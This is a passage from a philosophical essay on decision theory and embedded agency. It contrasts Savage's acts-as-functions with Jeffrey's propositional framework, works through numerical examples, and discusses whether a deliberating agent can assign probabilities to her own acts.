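|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

EU(study) = 0.3 × 9 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8

EU(don't study) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 3

Not studying is much worse in the middle column, so it no longer dominates, and she should study. This result doesn't depend on the assumption that studying can't hurt. She might give a credence of 0.05 to a fourth state, in which she would pass only if she *didn't* study, perhaps because studying would keep her up all night. If the other three credences then become 0.25, 0.65 and 0.05, the expected utilities are still 8 for studying and 3 for not studying.

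The repair answers one half of the complaint that standard theories treat outcomes as a function of the act while holding the rest of the world fixed. Savage does hold the state fixed when he compares two acts, but this means holding fixed how one thing depends on another. In the middle column, passing and everything that follows from it still vary with studying.

There are two catches. First, we got from 0.9 and 0.3 to the credences in the table by assuming that the states are independent of what she does. Suppose instead that studying for this exam has no effect, and that conscientious students tend both to study and to pass. Her chances of passing might still be 0.9 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she doesn't. But now there are only two states, "pass either way" and "fail either way", and not studying is better by one unit in each, as in her first table. The same conditional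 probabilities therefore favor studying in the first case and not studying in the second. Savage's framework can represent either case but doesn't determine which is true, so she has to supply an opinion about what depends on what. Causal decision theorists build on states of this kind, which they call dependency hypotheses, and Huttegger notes that this keeps them close to Savage.

Second, the middle state is a strange kind of fact. Suppose the student studies and passes. This rules out "fail either way" but not "pass either way" or "pass only if she studies". Her credences in those two states rise to 0.3/0.9 and 0.6/0.9, or one third and two thirds, but she can't learn from her transcript which was true. If a state were only a record of what happens, it would include that she studied and passed, but not how she would have done without studying.

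Savage's framework doesn't resolve the other half of Demski and Garrabrant's complaint, that Emmy has an environment and not a function from her actions to results. Savage lets her be uncertain about the function by dividing the states finely enough that each one fixes a function. But each state then specifies what would result from acts she doesn't perform. The framework assumes that there are such facts and doesn't explain how Emmy might work them out from a description of the world as it is.

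### Credences the framework cannot supply

The repaired table also leaves out her beliefs about whether she studies. It has three states and therefore 2³, or eight, events, including the impossible event and the certain one. None of them is the event that she studies, since every state is compatible with her studying and with her not studying. Suppose we divide each state into two possible worlds, one where she studies and one where she doesn't. Every event includes both worlds from a state or neither, so no event consists of just the three worlds where she studies.

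Passing is no longer an event either, because in the middle state she passes if she studies and fails if she doesn't. The repair stops her from reasoning badly about passing by removing it from the things she has credences in. The table only places the probability of passing between 0.3, the probability of the state in which she passes whatever she does, and 0.9, which adds the probability of the middle state. If she had a credence *a* that she will study, independent of the states, her credence in passing would be 0.3 + 0.6*a*, but Savage's framework doesn't include credences about her own acts.

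Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, argues that this gap is not peculiar to Savage. Elliott shows that dropping Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts does not close it, because an act falls outside the events if even one state is compatible both with the agent's performing it and with her not performing it. Luce and Krantz's 1971 theorem, for example, allows states to depend on acts and represents an act by a function defined for only some of the states. Many of their states are still compatible with more than one act, so the gap remains.

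To close the gap, a theorist would have to make every state determine what the agent does. But then no state would allow two options, and the decision table would have no column in which to compare them. Elliott concludes that the gap comes from representing acts as functions on states, and that it affects most of the theorems decision theorists have proved since Savage, including many that do not assume expected utility.

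Elliott's target is an argument that rational credences must obey the laws of probability, rather than the Cartesian boundary. On this argument, a rational agent's preferences meet Savage's conditions, so a probability function represents her credences, and her credences are therefore probabilities. The last step requires the function to cover everything she has credences in, but the function leaves out her credences about her acts and their outcomes. An agent with coherent credences about eggs may therefore still have incoherent ones about herself.

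His discussion does suggest a way out for Savage. We can take the probability function as a partial model, which represents some of the agent's credences and leaves out the rest. The framework is then compatible with her having an opinion about whether she will study. Elliott doubts that this is satisfactory. If her credences about acts depend on something besides her preferences, such as her evidence, it would be odd if her credences about eggs depended on her preferences alone. This is a difficulty only for philosophers who want to define credence in terms of preference, so others can accept the partial model.

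The claim that the agent has no beliefs about her own acts is therefore true of Savage's framework only for the options she is choosing between. The states can include her past acts, habits and health. Because only her current options are left out, the omission is harmless for many purposes, but not for Emmy's, since a theory that leaves out her opinion about her own next action can't describe how she reasons about herself. One remaining defence is that a deliberating agent has no such opinion, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds.

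### Small worlds and the grand world

The student's world contains only three states, so we could try to make room for her choice by using a larger one. Savage says that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and he is tempted to settle on the largest, "the exact and entire past, present, and future history of the universe". His main objection is that the phrase is vague. An embedded agent raises a further problem, because the entire history of the universe includes whether she studies. A history in which she studies doesn't specify what would have happened if she hadn't.

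Savage avoids this because enlarging the world moves more of the agent's conduct out of the states and into the act. He treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of a plan. For the cook, "break the egg into the bowl" is replaced by several acts, such as "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast". In the limit, a person makes only one decision in her whole life, how to live, and she makes it in view of every possible state. Savage calls this the grand decision and its setting the grand world. A state in the student's small world could describe whether she will go swimming next week, but in the grand world that is part of her plan.

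Savage knew that nobody can make the grand decision. He contrasts two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and says that following the first all the way would be "utterly ridiculous", since we can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice we isolate a small world and look before we leap within it. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses his proverbs to define a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. It argues that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and says that Savage held the same view very firmly.

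Savage thinks that isolating a small world is a matter of judgment, for which there may be no sharp general rules. A mistake can distort the agent's apparent beliefs. In his example, Jones is choosing between tickets for lotteries that offer cars as prizes. How much he would enjoy winning the convertible depends on things he doesn't know yet, such as whether he will get a holiday somewhere warm. Each outcome in the small world, such as winning the convertible, is therefore really an uncertain act in the grand one.

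A pared-down version shows what can go wrong. Say that Jones has a credence of 0.5 in the warm holiday, and that the convertible is worth 3 to him if he gets it and 1 if he doesn't. One ticket wins the car if he gets the holiday, and another wins it if he doesn't. He prefers the first ticket, because the car is worth more to him then. A theorist who treats the car as a fixed outcome will conclude that Jones thinks the holiday more likely than not. From Savage's formula for such cases, the theorist would calculate a credence of

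(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

although Jones's real credence is 0.5. Savage calls a small world with this defect a pseudo-microcosm. He felt that the danger of being taken in by one was remote, but he couldn't find a usable test for it, and he saw this as a reason for caution.

Savage's defenders can use small worlds to explain part of the boundary between the agent and the world. A table about omelets may omit the agent because whoever drew it had no reason to include her. But simplification can't explain everything, because the boundary remains in the grand world, where nothing is left out for convenience and the agent's entire life is on the side of the acts.

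### Putting acts into the states

Game theorists have a model that does put acts into the states. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, holds that a Bayesian should be able to assign probabilities to everything, including a player's choice of strategy. He describes a state of the world as "a definite specification of all parameters that may be the object of uncertainty" (quoted in Frahm 2015, *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*), and these parameters include what the players do. Such a state is easiest to think of as a description by an observer outside the game, to whom a player's move is one more unknown fact.

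Suppose Ann and Bob drive up to a crossroads with a traffic light. There are two states, each with probability 1/2. In one, Ann goes and Bob stops, and in the other, Ann stops and Bob goes. "Ann goes" is then an event with probability 1/2. If all of Savage's followers defined states this way, no one could object that the agent's acts lie outside the domain of belief.

Ann does as well as she can in both states, given what Bob does. Suppose crossing without delay is worth 1 to her, waiting 0 and a crash −10. In the first state, Bob stops, so she gets 1 by going and would have got 0 by stopping. In the second, Bob goes, so she gets 0 by stopping and would have got −10 by going. Bob also does as well as he can in both states, given what Ann does. This is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which no player can expect to gain by departing from her part, given what she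 knows.

To make these comparisons, we had to consider Ann and Bob both stopping and both going, though neither combination is a state in the model. We got the 0 and the −10 from the game's payoff table, which lists a result for every pair of moves, including pairs that never occur. Aumann's states give Ann's move a probability, but they don't include the result she would have got from the other move. For that we still need a function from her acts to their results, which the theorist specified before Ann made her move.

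## Jeffrey's acts as propositions about the world

In Aumann's model, Ann's move has a probability, but a function the theorist wrote down beforehand still determines the result of the move she doesn't make. Jeffrey's framework has no such function. He treats an act as a proposition the agent can make true, such as "she studies tonight". She can believe, doubt, hope for or dread this proposition, just as she can the propositions that it will rain or that she will pass.

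### One algebra for everything

The framework starts from a single collection of propositions. Herrmann describes it as a Boolean algebra, which means that whenever it contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". One member is certain and one is impossible. The same algebra contains "It will rain tomorrow", "I pass", "I am 80 percent confident that I will pass" and "I study", so it also contains "I study and it rains".

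Savage gives probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and his agent ranks acts. Jeffrey's agent has a probability and a utility for every proposition in the algebra, and she ranks all of them except the impossible one. Roughly, she prefers A to B if she would rather learn that A is true than that B is. The philosopher Arif Ahmed calls the quantity she cares about "news value". A person can prefer fine weather to rain in this sense without having any influence over the weather. Ranking "I study" above "I don't study" is the same sort of attitude, except that the agent can choose whether to study.

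### Averaging and impartiality

Like Savage's agent, Jeffrey's must be able to rank any two of the things she has preferences about, and her ranking must be transitive. It must also meet a technical continuity condition. Two further axioms make the theory distinctive. In what follows, A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them.

The averaging axiom applies to any A and B that cannot both be true:

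if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B

if A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B

News that one of two things is true is no better than news of the better one and no worse than news of the worse one. The student would rather pass without studying than pass after studying. Hearing only that she will pass should please her less than hearing that she will pass without studying, and more than hearing that she will pass after studying.

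The impartiality axiom lets us compare probabilities. Suppose the student has a ticket in a prize draw. She would like a kettle and a toaster equally, at 1 unit each, and a bicycle much more, at 10. Her credences are 0.3 that she wins the kettle, 0.1 that she wins the toaster and 0.1 that she wins the bicycle. The news that she has won either the kettle or the bicycle is worth

(0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.4 = 3.25

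while the news that she has won either the toaster or the bicycle is worth

(0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 5.5

She prefers to hear about the toaster or the bicycle, because the toaster is less probable than the kettle and so takes up less of the good news. If the two had been equally probable, she would have been indifferent. We can therefore test whether she thinks A and B equally probable by joining each of them to a third proposition C. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whichever C we use:

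if A ~ B, and (A or C) ~ (B or C) for some C that she does not like exactly as much as A, then (A or C) ~ (B or C) for every such C

where no two of A, B and C can be true together. Herrmann admits that this is "kind of cheating", since the axiom only looks reasonable if we already imagine that she maximizes expected utility. Jeffrey made the same point himself.

### Bolker's theorem

Bolker proved that these axioms are enough. If the algebra is rich enough, in a sense explained below, and the agent's ranking satisfies the axioms, then there are a probability function P and a function v such that she likes A at least as much as B if and only if U(A) is at least as great as U(B), where

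U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

The function v is a signed measure, which means it adds up over incompatible propositions, as a probability does, but can be negative. We can think of v(A) as the total value in A, with each way for A to be true weighted by its probability. Dividing by P(A) gives the average value.

For example, suppose the student has a credence of 0.5 that she will study for her exam. As before, her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't.

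| | P | U | v = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | 9 | 4.05 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Don't study and pass | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Don't study and fail | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

We find the utility of passing by adding the two rows in which she passes. Together they have a v of 5.55 and a probability of 0.6, so U(pass) = 5.55/0.6 = 9.25, a weighted average of the two rows' utilities, 9 and 10. Adding the two rows in which she studies gives U(study) = 4/0.5 = 8, and the utility of not studying is 1.5/0.5 = 3. The calculation is the same for passing as for studying, even though she can choose to study but can't simply choose to pass.

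### Why the student needs no special states

From Bolker's theorem we can derive a formula that looks more like ordinary expected utility. Take any partition, that is, any list of propositions of which exactly one is true. Then

U(A) = the sum over the propositions S in the list of U(A and S) × P(S | A)

With "pass" and "fail" as the partition, this gives

U(study) = 9 × 0.9 + (−1) × 0.1 = 8

U(don't study) = 10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 3

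Savage's repaired table gave the same values, but only after we replaced "pass" and "fail" with three states that described how passing depends on studying. With Jeffrey's formula, the student can keep her original columns because each row has its own probability of passing. Her first calculation failed because it used the same probability for both rows.

She could instead have used Savage's three states, or "rain" and "no rain", as long as she knew the utility of each combination. Every partition gives 8 for studying, for the same reason that the average height of a school's pupils is the same whether we sort them by age or by eye color, provided we weight each group by its size.

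Her credence that she will study, P(study), doesn't affect the result either. If it is only 0.2, then v(study) falls to 0.18 × 9 + 0.02 × (−1) = 1.6, and the ratio v(study)/P(study) is still 8. But the ratio is undefined if P(study) is zero, which causes trouble for an agent who can predict her own choice.

In the other version of the exam, where only conscientiousness linked studying with passing, the conditional probabilities were still 0.9 and 0.3, so Jeffrey's formula still recommends studying, while Savage's table recommended against it. The student can believe that studying makes no difference, because this is a proposition in her algebra, but the belief affects U(study) only through the conditional probabilities. She doesn't need to find independent states to use the formula, but that is because it doesn't distinguish between causing a pass and being evidence of one. This is also why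 an agent who follows it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

A causal decision theorist can accept Jeffrey's framework and reject this rule. Herrmann notes that the philosopher James Joyce defines the causal rule within that framework. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce also allows a causal theorist to use Savage's theorem, provided the agent is certain that the states don't depend on what she does. So neither framework commits its user to one side of the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

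### The agent within her own beliefs

The first of the five claims, that the agent's acts lie outside what she has beliefs about, is false of Jeffrey's framework. His algebra includes the propositions that the student will study and that she will pass, and in the table above her credences in them are 0.5 and 0.6. Savage's framework could not supply either credence. She can also have desires about things she doesn't simply choose, such as passing, which she values at 9.25.

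This is most of what Herrmann means by richness, which requires the agent to take the same attitudes towards propositions about herself as towards any others. Richness doesn't commit her to a particular physics, so she may believe in angels and need not think the world is deterministic. Herrmann's naturalism is first-personal, in that the model has to fit how the agent thinks nature works.

Bayesian theory has long included propositions about the agent's own mind. According to one version of the principle of reflection, her credence in A should be *r* given that her future credence in A will be *r*. For example, given that the results of a practice test will leave the student 70 percent confident of passing, her credence now that she will pass should be 70 percent. To state this principle, the algebra must contain a proposition about her future credence. The Alignment Forum entry's statement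 that theories such as Bayesianism separate the agent from the things she has beliefs about therefore fits Savage's treatment of current options, but not Bayesian epistemology in general.

In the two-button problem, Emmy couldn't tell which of the worlds where she presses A should determine A's score. In Jeffrey's framework, nobody has to choose one. The proposition "Emmy presses A" is true in all of those worlds, and its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by each world's probability given that she presses A.

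The average may still be bad advice. Suppose pressing A has utility 10 if her finger slipped or she misread the labels, but −20 if her brain is faulty. If the probability of a fault given that she presses A is 0.5, then U(A) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. Pressing B has utility 7, so she presses B, even if her brain is sound and A would have been better. Demski and Garrabrant had this kind of case in mind when they said that uncertainty makes the scores well defined but not sensible. Their objection still applies in Jeffrey's framework, but there it is an objection to evidential reasoning rather than to leaving the agent out of the world.

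Jeffrey's framework also does not fully meet Herrmann's own requirement of richness. "I study" and "it rains" are both propositions, and nothing in the algebra marks which one the agent can decide, so the agent's options still come from outside the theory.

### War, weather and a billion dollars

Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it doesn't use gambles or anything else that involves causation, and Herrmann agrees.

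To see what it amounts to, take the act in Savage's framework that yields nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't. An agent who thinks that rain is 0.5 probable must treat this act as carrying an even chance of war. The closest thing in Jeffrey's algebra is the proposition "it rains and there is war, or it stays dry and there is peace". Suppose she thinks that war has a probability of 0.001 and has nothing to do with the weather. Then this proposition has a probability of

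0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.5

and the part of it in which there is war has a probability of only 0.0005. Given that the proposition is true, the probability of war is 0.0005/0.5, which is still 0.001. To her the proposition is little more than a roundabout forecast of a dry day. She can rank it with the beliefs she has, without imagining a machine that starts a war when it rains.

Jeffrey says his agent has to consider "a less bewildering variety of entities". This can't mean there are fewer of them. With 10 states and 10 outcomes, Savage's agent ranks 10 billion acts. If all 100 combinations of a state and an outcome are possible, we can form 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 propositions from them, more than a million trillion trillion. But Jeffrey's agent can judge every one of these propositions by her actual opinions about which outcomes go with which states, while many of Savage's acts require causal connections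 that she thinks don't exist.

Herrmann gives a case in which the difference reverses a preference. He would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars in the mail next week than have fine weather. Suppose two of Savage's acts each bring nuclear war if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, one brings fine weather and the other brings the billion dollars. Savage's sure-thing principle requires Herrmann to prefer the act with the money, because the acts differ only if the coin lands tails, and he prefers the money to fine weather. The independence axiom requires the same in the earlier expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose agents rank lotteries with given probabilities.

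In Jeffrey's framework the corresponding choice is between two propositions, "there will be war or fine weather" and "there will be war or I will receive a billion dollars". Herrmann prefers "war or fine weather". Fine weather is quite likely and a billion dollars in the mail is not, so learning that either war or the money is coming would almost certainly mean that war is coming.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Let war have a probability of 0.001 and a utility of −1,000,000, fine weather a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 1, and the money a probability of one in a million and a utility of 1,000. Assume that no two of the three can happen together, as Herrmann does. Then

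U(war or fine weather) = (−1,000 + 0.5) / 0.501 ≈ −1,995

U(war or the money) = (−1,000 + 0.001) / 0.001001 = −999,000

The probability of war is about 0.002 given "war or fine weather" and about 0.999 given "war or the money". With the coin, the probability of war is 0.5 either way, and the act with the money is better by 0.5 × (1,000 − 1), or 499.5.

Both preferences are reasonable, and there is no paradox, because joining propositions with "or" doesn't make a gamble. When Savage or von Neumann and Morgenstern combine two outcomes, the coin or the lottery fixes the probability of each. When Jeffrey joins two propositions, each keeps the probability the agent already gave it. Averaging is therefore weaker than the sure-thing principle. It requires "war or fine weather" to be better than war and worse than fine weather, but doesn't determine how it compares with "war or the money".

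### What austerity costs

Savage used his strange acts to measure the agent's credences. Without them, her preferences no longer determine her credences completely. Suppose that a farmer's utilities all lie between −1 and 1, and that the certain proposition has utility 0. We can represent him as having a credence of 0.5 in rain, with a utility of 0.4 for rain and −0.4 for no rain. We can then replace each proposition's utility U by U/(1 + U/2) and multiply its probability by 1 + U/2. His credence in rain becomes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the utilities become 1/3 for rain and −1/2 for no rain. This change keeps all propositions in the same order of utility, so both sets of numbers fit his preferences equally well, and we can't tell from those preferences whether he thinks rain is 50 percent or 60 percent probable.

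Bolker's uniqueness theorem says exactly how much freedom there is. P′ and v′ represent the same preferences as P and v if and only if

v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP

for some numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc > 0, where P′ must give the certain proposition a probability of 1 and every possible proposition a positive one. The utilities then change to

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

In Savage's theory we can change only the zero and the unit, which is the special case where c is 0 and d is 1. The farmer's example has a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1.

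Herrmann lists several ways to get a unique probability. One is to require utilities with no upper or lower limit. Then c has to be zero, since otherwise cU + d, and therefore the new probability, would be negative for some propositions. But this makes the measurement of a farmer's opinion about rain depend on whether there are limits to how good or bad things could be for him.

The other remedies add something to preference. Joyce adds conditions on comparative belief, meaning which of two propositions the agent thinks more probable. Ahmed starts from the agent's judgments that she is equally confident of two propositions. If the farmer is equally confident of rain and of heads on a fair coin, we can rule out the 60 percent. Joyce also thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference. His view fits Jeffrey's framework well, since an agent who has opinions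 about her own acts presumably gets some of them from evidence, as she gets her opinions about eggs. But an economist who hoped to infer a person's credences from her choices alone will see this as a loss, and on this point Savage's framework has the advantage.

*Probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, treats the same slack as a merit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern give the agent probabilities and ask her to rank arbitrary lotteries. Jeffrey and Bolker ask only for preferences that fit her current beliefs, which makes her preferences more "situated". On this view, it is realistic that an observer can't fully separate her beliefs from her values.

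The second drawback is the size of the algebra. Bolker's theorem requires it to be atomless, so that we can always divide a possible proposition into two more specific ones. (It must also be complete, so that even an infinite set of propositions has a weakest proposition that implies all of them and a strongest one that all of them imply.) The four rows of the student's table don't give us an atomless algebra, because nothing in the table divides "study and pass" any further. We can still apply the formula for U to these rows, but the theorem doesn't apply to an agent who can think of only these four cases. To make it apply, we would have to add endless detail, such as an unlimited series of coin tosses. Savage needed something similar, so this is not a reason to prefer his theory. But an agent with a small brain, such as Emmy, cannot literally have the attitudes that the theorem describes.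 Herrmann accepts this and deliberately studies an ideal reasoner, to separate the question of whether an agent can see herself as part of nature from the question of whether her brain is big enough.

### Events without worlds

Demski finds the atomless algebra attractive. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he opposes the view that a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and that her utility function scores each one. If every proposition can be divided further, no proposition describes everything, and there are no complete worlds for a utility function to score. The agent has beliefs about whatever she can think about. Tables and chairs are on an equal footing with quarks, and there need not be any "view from nowhere" of the universe as a whole. Demski adds that Jeffrey doesn't seem committed to atomlessness as a philosophical position.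 Herrmann is more cautious about atomlessness, and points out that we can still recover a utility function on possible worlds from Jeffrey's theory.

Demski's example is a button that the agent may press on any day she likes. She gets 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. Suppose that we had to calculate the utility of a whole history by computer from a record of what happens each day. For a history in which she never presses the button, the computer would search forever, because no finite part of the record shows that she won't press it later. In Jeffrey's framework she needs only a credence that she will press it. Say that her credence is 1/2 that she never will, 1/4 that she will on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The prospect is then worth

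0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

After one day without a press, her credence that she ever will falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After two such days they are 1/5 and −6. At no point does she have to evaluate an infinite history. (She would in fact press the button at once, as Demski notes, since that is worth 10.)

A reviewer of the post objected that scoring propositions instead of worlds doesn't guarantee that the agent can compute the scores. In the reviewer's example, someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on the day whose number equals the number of steps the program takes to halt. The probability of a press on any given day is computable, but the probability that there will ever be one is not. The reviewer also asked in what language the agent frames her propositions and how she revises their values as she learns, and called the framework at best a hint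 of a solution. Demski says that his real position relies more on logical induction than on the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, and he later called his contrast between the two views a "false dichotomy" that he had set up for illustration.

The post still matters for the dispute because Demski co-wrote the fullest statement of the charge. Here he defends a theory from 1965 and says he is mostly passing on insights Jeffrey had decades ago. Ben Pace, who helped write the Alignment Forum entry, describes the post as a key step, at least for him, from the existing philosophy of agents to a philosophy of embedded ones. So some people who object to a Cartesian boundary look for the alternative inside standard decision theory.

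### The next action or the whole policy

AI theorists have made a similar distinction. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies Savage's theory as dualistic and presents the evidential and causal theories as the two main non-dualistic approaches. Hutter invented AIXI, the standard example of a dualistic agent.

In their model an unobserved state *s* of the environment can influence both the agent's action *a* and what she then observes, *e*. They represent Savage's theory by a function that gives a probability for each observation, given an action. If the same hidden state affects both, they say, it isn't clear what this function should be. Two answers are

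Evidential: P(e | a) = the sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

Causal: P(e | do(a)) = the sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The notation do(a) means that we imagine setting the action from outside, which leaves her credence in the hidden state unchanged. Everitt and his co-authors observe that we can put either answer into Savage's formula, so his theory needs a further specification of whether to act evidentially or causally. The student likewise had to supply her own opinion about what depends on what.

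They illustrate the disagreement with a parasite that makes its hosts ill and also fond of cats. An agent meets a kitten that she would enjoy petting. Petting it would be evidence that she has the parasite but would not infect her, so she should not pet the kitten under the evidential rule but should under the causal rule.

A new question arises when the agent acts more than once. Her policy is a rule that says what she will do after every possible history of actions and observations. An evidential agent who is choosing her first action can condition on that action alone, or on her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that may never occur. Everitt and colleagues define a theory for each. In symbols, the probability she uses for her next observation is either

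P(next observation | history, next action)

or

P(next observation | history, next action, all later actions follow the policy)

To show that the two can give different advice, they let the agent see a doctor before she knows whether she will meet a kitten. A rough version of the arithmetic explains why. Suppose that half of all people have the parasite, and that 80 percent of those who have it would pet a kitten, against 20 percent of the rest. Being ill costs 10, and the doctor, who can cure the parasite, costs 4. If the agent conditions only on staying away from the doctor, the parasite remains 0.5 probable and the expected cost of illness is 5, so she pays the doctor. But if she also conditions on the fact that she would refuse a kitten, the probability of the parasite falls to

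(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

and the expected cost of illness to 2. She stays at home, reassured by her own reaction to a kitten she may never meet.

Jeffrey's algebra can contain both "I stay at home" and "I stay at home and follow this policy", and the two may have different utilities. His framework doesn't specify which kind of proposition the agent should compare. This problem arises only for an agent who treats some of her own conduct as evidence, because she must then decide how much of it to treat that way. It doesn't arise for Savage, who treated a chain of decisions as one choice of a plan, because his agent never treats her plan as evidence. Nor does it arise in the causal theory. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probability for the next observation as intervening on the next action, since an imagined intervention gives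 the agent no evidence about the hidden state.

A theorist can change what the causal agent does by moving some uncertainty from the hidden state into the randomness of the environment, even though the probabilities of all actions and observations stay the same. This doesn't affect the evidential agents, for much the same reason that the student could use any partition she liked. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

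Evidential agents can also treat information oddly. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look. After looking, they would take both boxes, because their choice would no longer be evidence about the box's contents, so they expect to find it empty if they look. Everitt and colleagues, who judge theories by how much utility an agent ends up with, conclude that neither theory is fully satisfactory, since the causal theory does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential theory does badly in the parasite case. A defender of the causal rule would dispute the verdict on Newcomb's problem, but the parasite case still shows that having beliefs about one's own acts doesn't by itself lead to good decisions.

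They also deny that either theory is fully physicalistic, because neither kind of agent has a model of the environment that includes the agent herself. Their example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of its own code. The copy defects if and only if the program does, but this link is logical, not causal, and their causal graphs leave it out. That is a limitation of the graphs more than of Jeffrey's framework. An agent with his algebra can be certain, conditional on each of her acts, that her copy does the same. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 to her and mutual defection 1, then U(cooperate) = 2 and U(defect) = 1, provided that she gives each act nonzero probability.

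## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts

In Jeffrey's framework, the student has a credence that she will study, just as she has a credence that it will rain. Some philosophers deny that she can have a credence that she will study while she is still deciding whether to. If they are right, Jeffrey's answer to the claim that the agent's acts lie outside her beliefs fails just when she has to choose, and choosing differs in principle from predicting.

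Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", and defended it in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). Wolfgang Spohn had already argued for it in 1977, in a paper on Luce and Krantz's generalization of Savage. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent must not assign a probability of zero or one to any of her options, from a strong thesis, that she must not assign them any probabilities at all. Jeffrey accepted the weak thesis, so the dispute about his framework concerns the strong one.

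Levi's ban covers only the choice the agent is making now. Other people may predict that choice, and she may predict what she will choose next week. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If the host then asks whether he *expects* to order toast today, it is hard to see how he could answer except by deciding.

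### What the ban would remove

The student may be able to use Jeffrey's formula without violating the ban. The formula uses her chances of passing given each act, 0.9 and 0.3. Defining those numbers as ratios would require her to have a credence that she will study, but the formula doesn't require that definition. Rabinowicz suggests that she could have the conditional probabilities without probabilities for the acts, as long as the missing probabilities could be added consistently. Ramsey also thought that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*. Bolker's theorem would need more revision, because it assigns a probability to every proposition in the algebra.

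The ban does, however, reach well beyond the acts themselves. By the laws of probability,

P(study) = [P(pass) − P(pass | don't study)] / [P(pass | study) − P(pass | don't study)]

Suppose an agent's credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. If her overall credence that she will pass is 0.6, her credence that she will study has to be (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 0.5. So if she can't have a credence that she will study, she can't have an overall credence that she will pass either. Savage's repaired table also lacked these credences, but on Levi's view that isn't a defect, because a deliberating agent doesn't have them.

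In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses a similar calculation against Newcomb's problem. Suppose we specify only that the agent takes one box with probability 0.9 if the predictor foresaw one box, and 0.1 if he foresaw two. The evidential rule needs the reverse, the probability of each prediction given her choice. If she thinks it 0.5 probable that he foresaw one box, the probability that he did so given that she takes one box is 0.9. If she thinks it 0.2 probable, the figure drops to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. But each starting point also implies a probability that she will take one box (0.5 in the first case, 0.26 in the second), and the ban rules out any such probability. Levi concludes that this specification doesn't describe a proper decision problem, so it can't set the evidential and causal rules against each other. His objection doesn't apply if we directly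 give her the probability of the million conditional on each choice.

Levi thinks his claim that deliberation crowds out prediction also undermines correlated equilibrium. In Aumann's model of the crossroads, both players assign probability 1/2 to the event that Ann goes. If Levi's claim is right, Ann can't assign this probability while she is deciding whether to go.

### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi start from an old way of measuring credence. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if a proposition is true. The bet is fair for an agent if she is as willing to buy it as to sell it, and the ratio C/S in a fair bet is her betting rate. If her fair price for a bet that pays 200 is 90, her betting rate is 0.45, and so her credence by this method is also 0.45.

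Now offer the student bets that she will *not* study. Not studying is worth 5 units less to her than studying, so winning the bet makes up for it only if her net gain, S − C, is more than 5. Here are three such bets, in units of utility:

| Price | Stake | Price ÷ stake | Net gain | Not studying and winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 0.67 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | 5 |
| 54 | 60 | 0.90 | 6 | 9 |

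She would get 8 by refusing to bet and studying. So she should take the first and third bets and not study, and she should refuse the second. Yet the first and second bets have the same odds, and the third has much worse odds than the second. As Spohn says, her willingness to bet depends on what she would gain, not on the odds. She has no betting rate for not studying, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence in it.

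Rabinowicz finds a hidden assumption here. If the student took the first bet and then studied after all, she would end up with 8 − 12, or −4, so she should take it only if she is confident that she won't study after taking it. If Spohn assumes that she is certain of this because she is certain of her own rationality, he contradicts the weak thesis, since an agent who knows what is rational could then be certain of her choice. But a version of the argument works without certainty. If she merely thinks it probable that she would take the bet and not study, the offer makes her more confident that she won't study, so we can't use it to measure her earlier credence.

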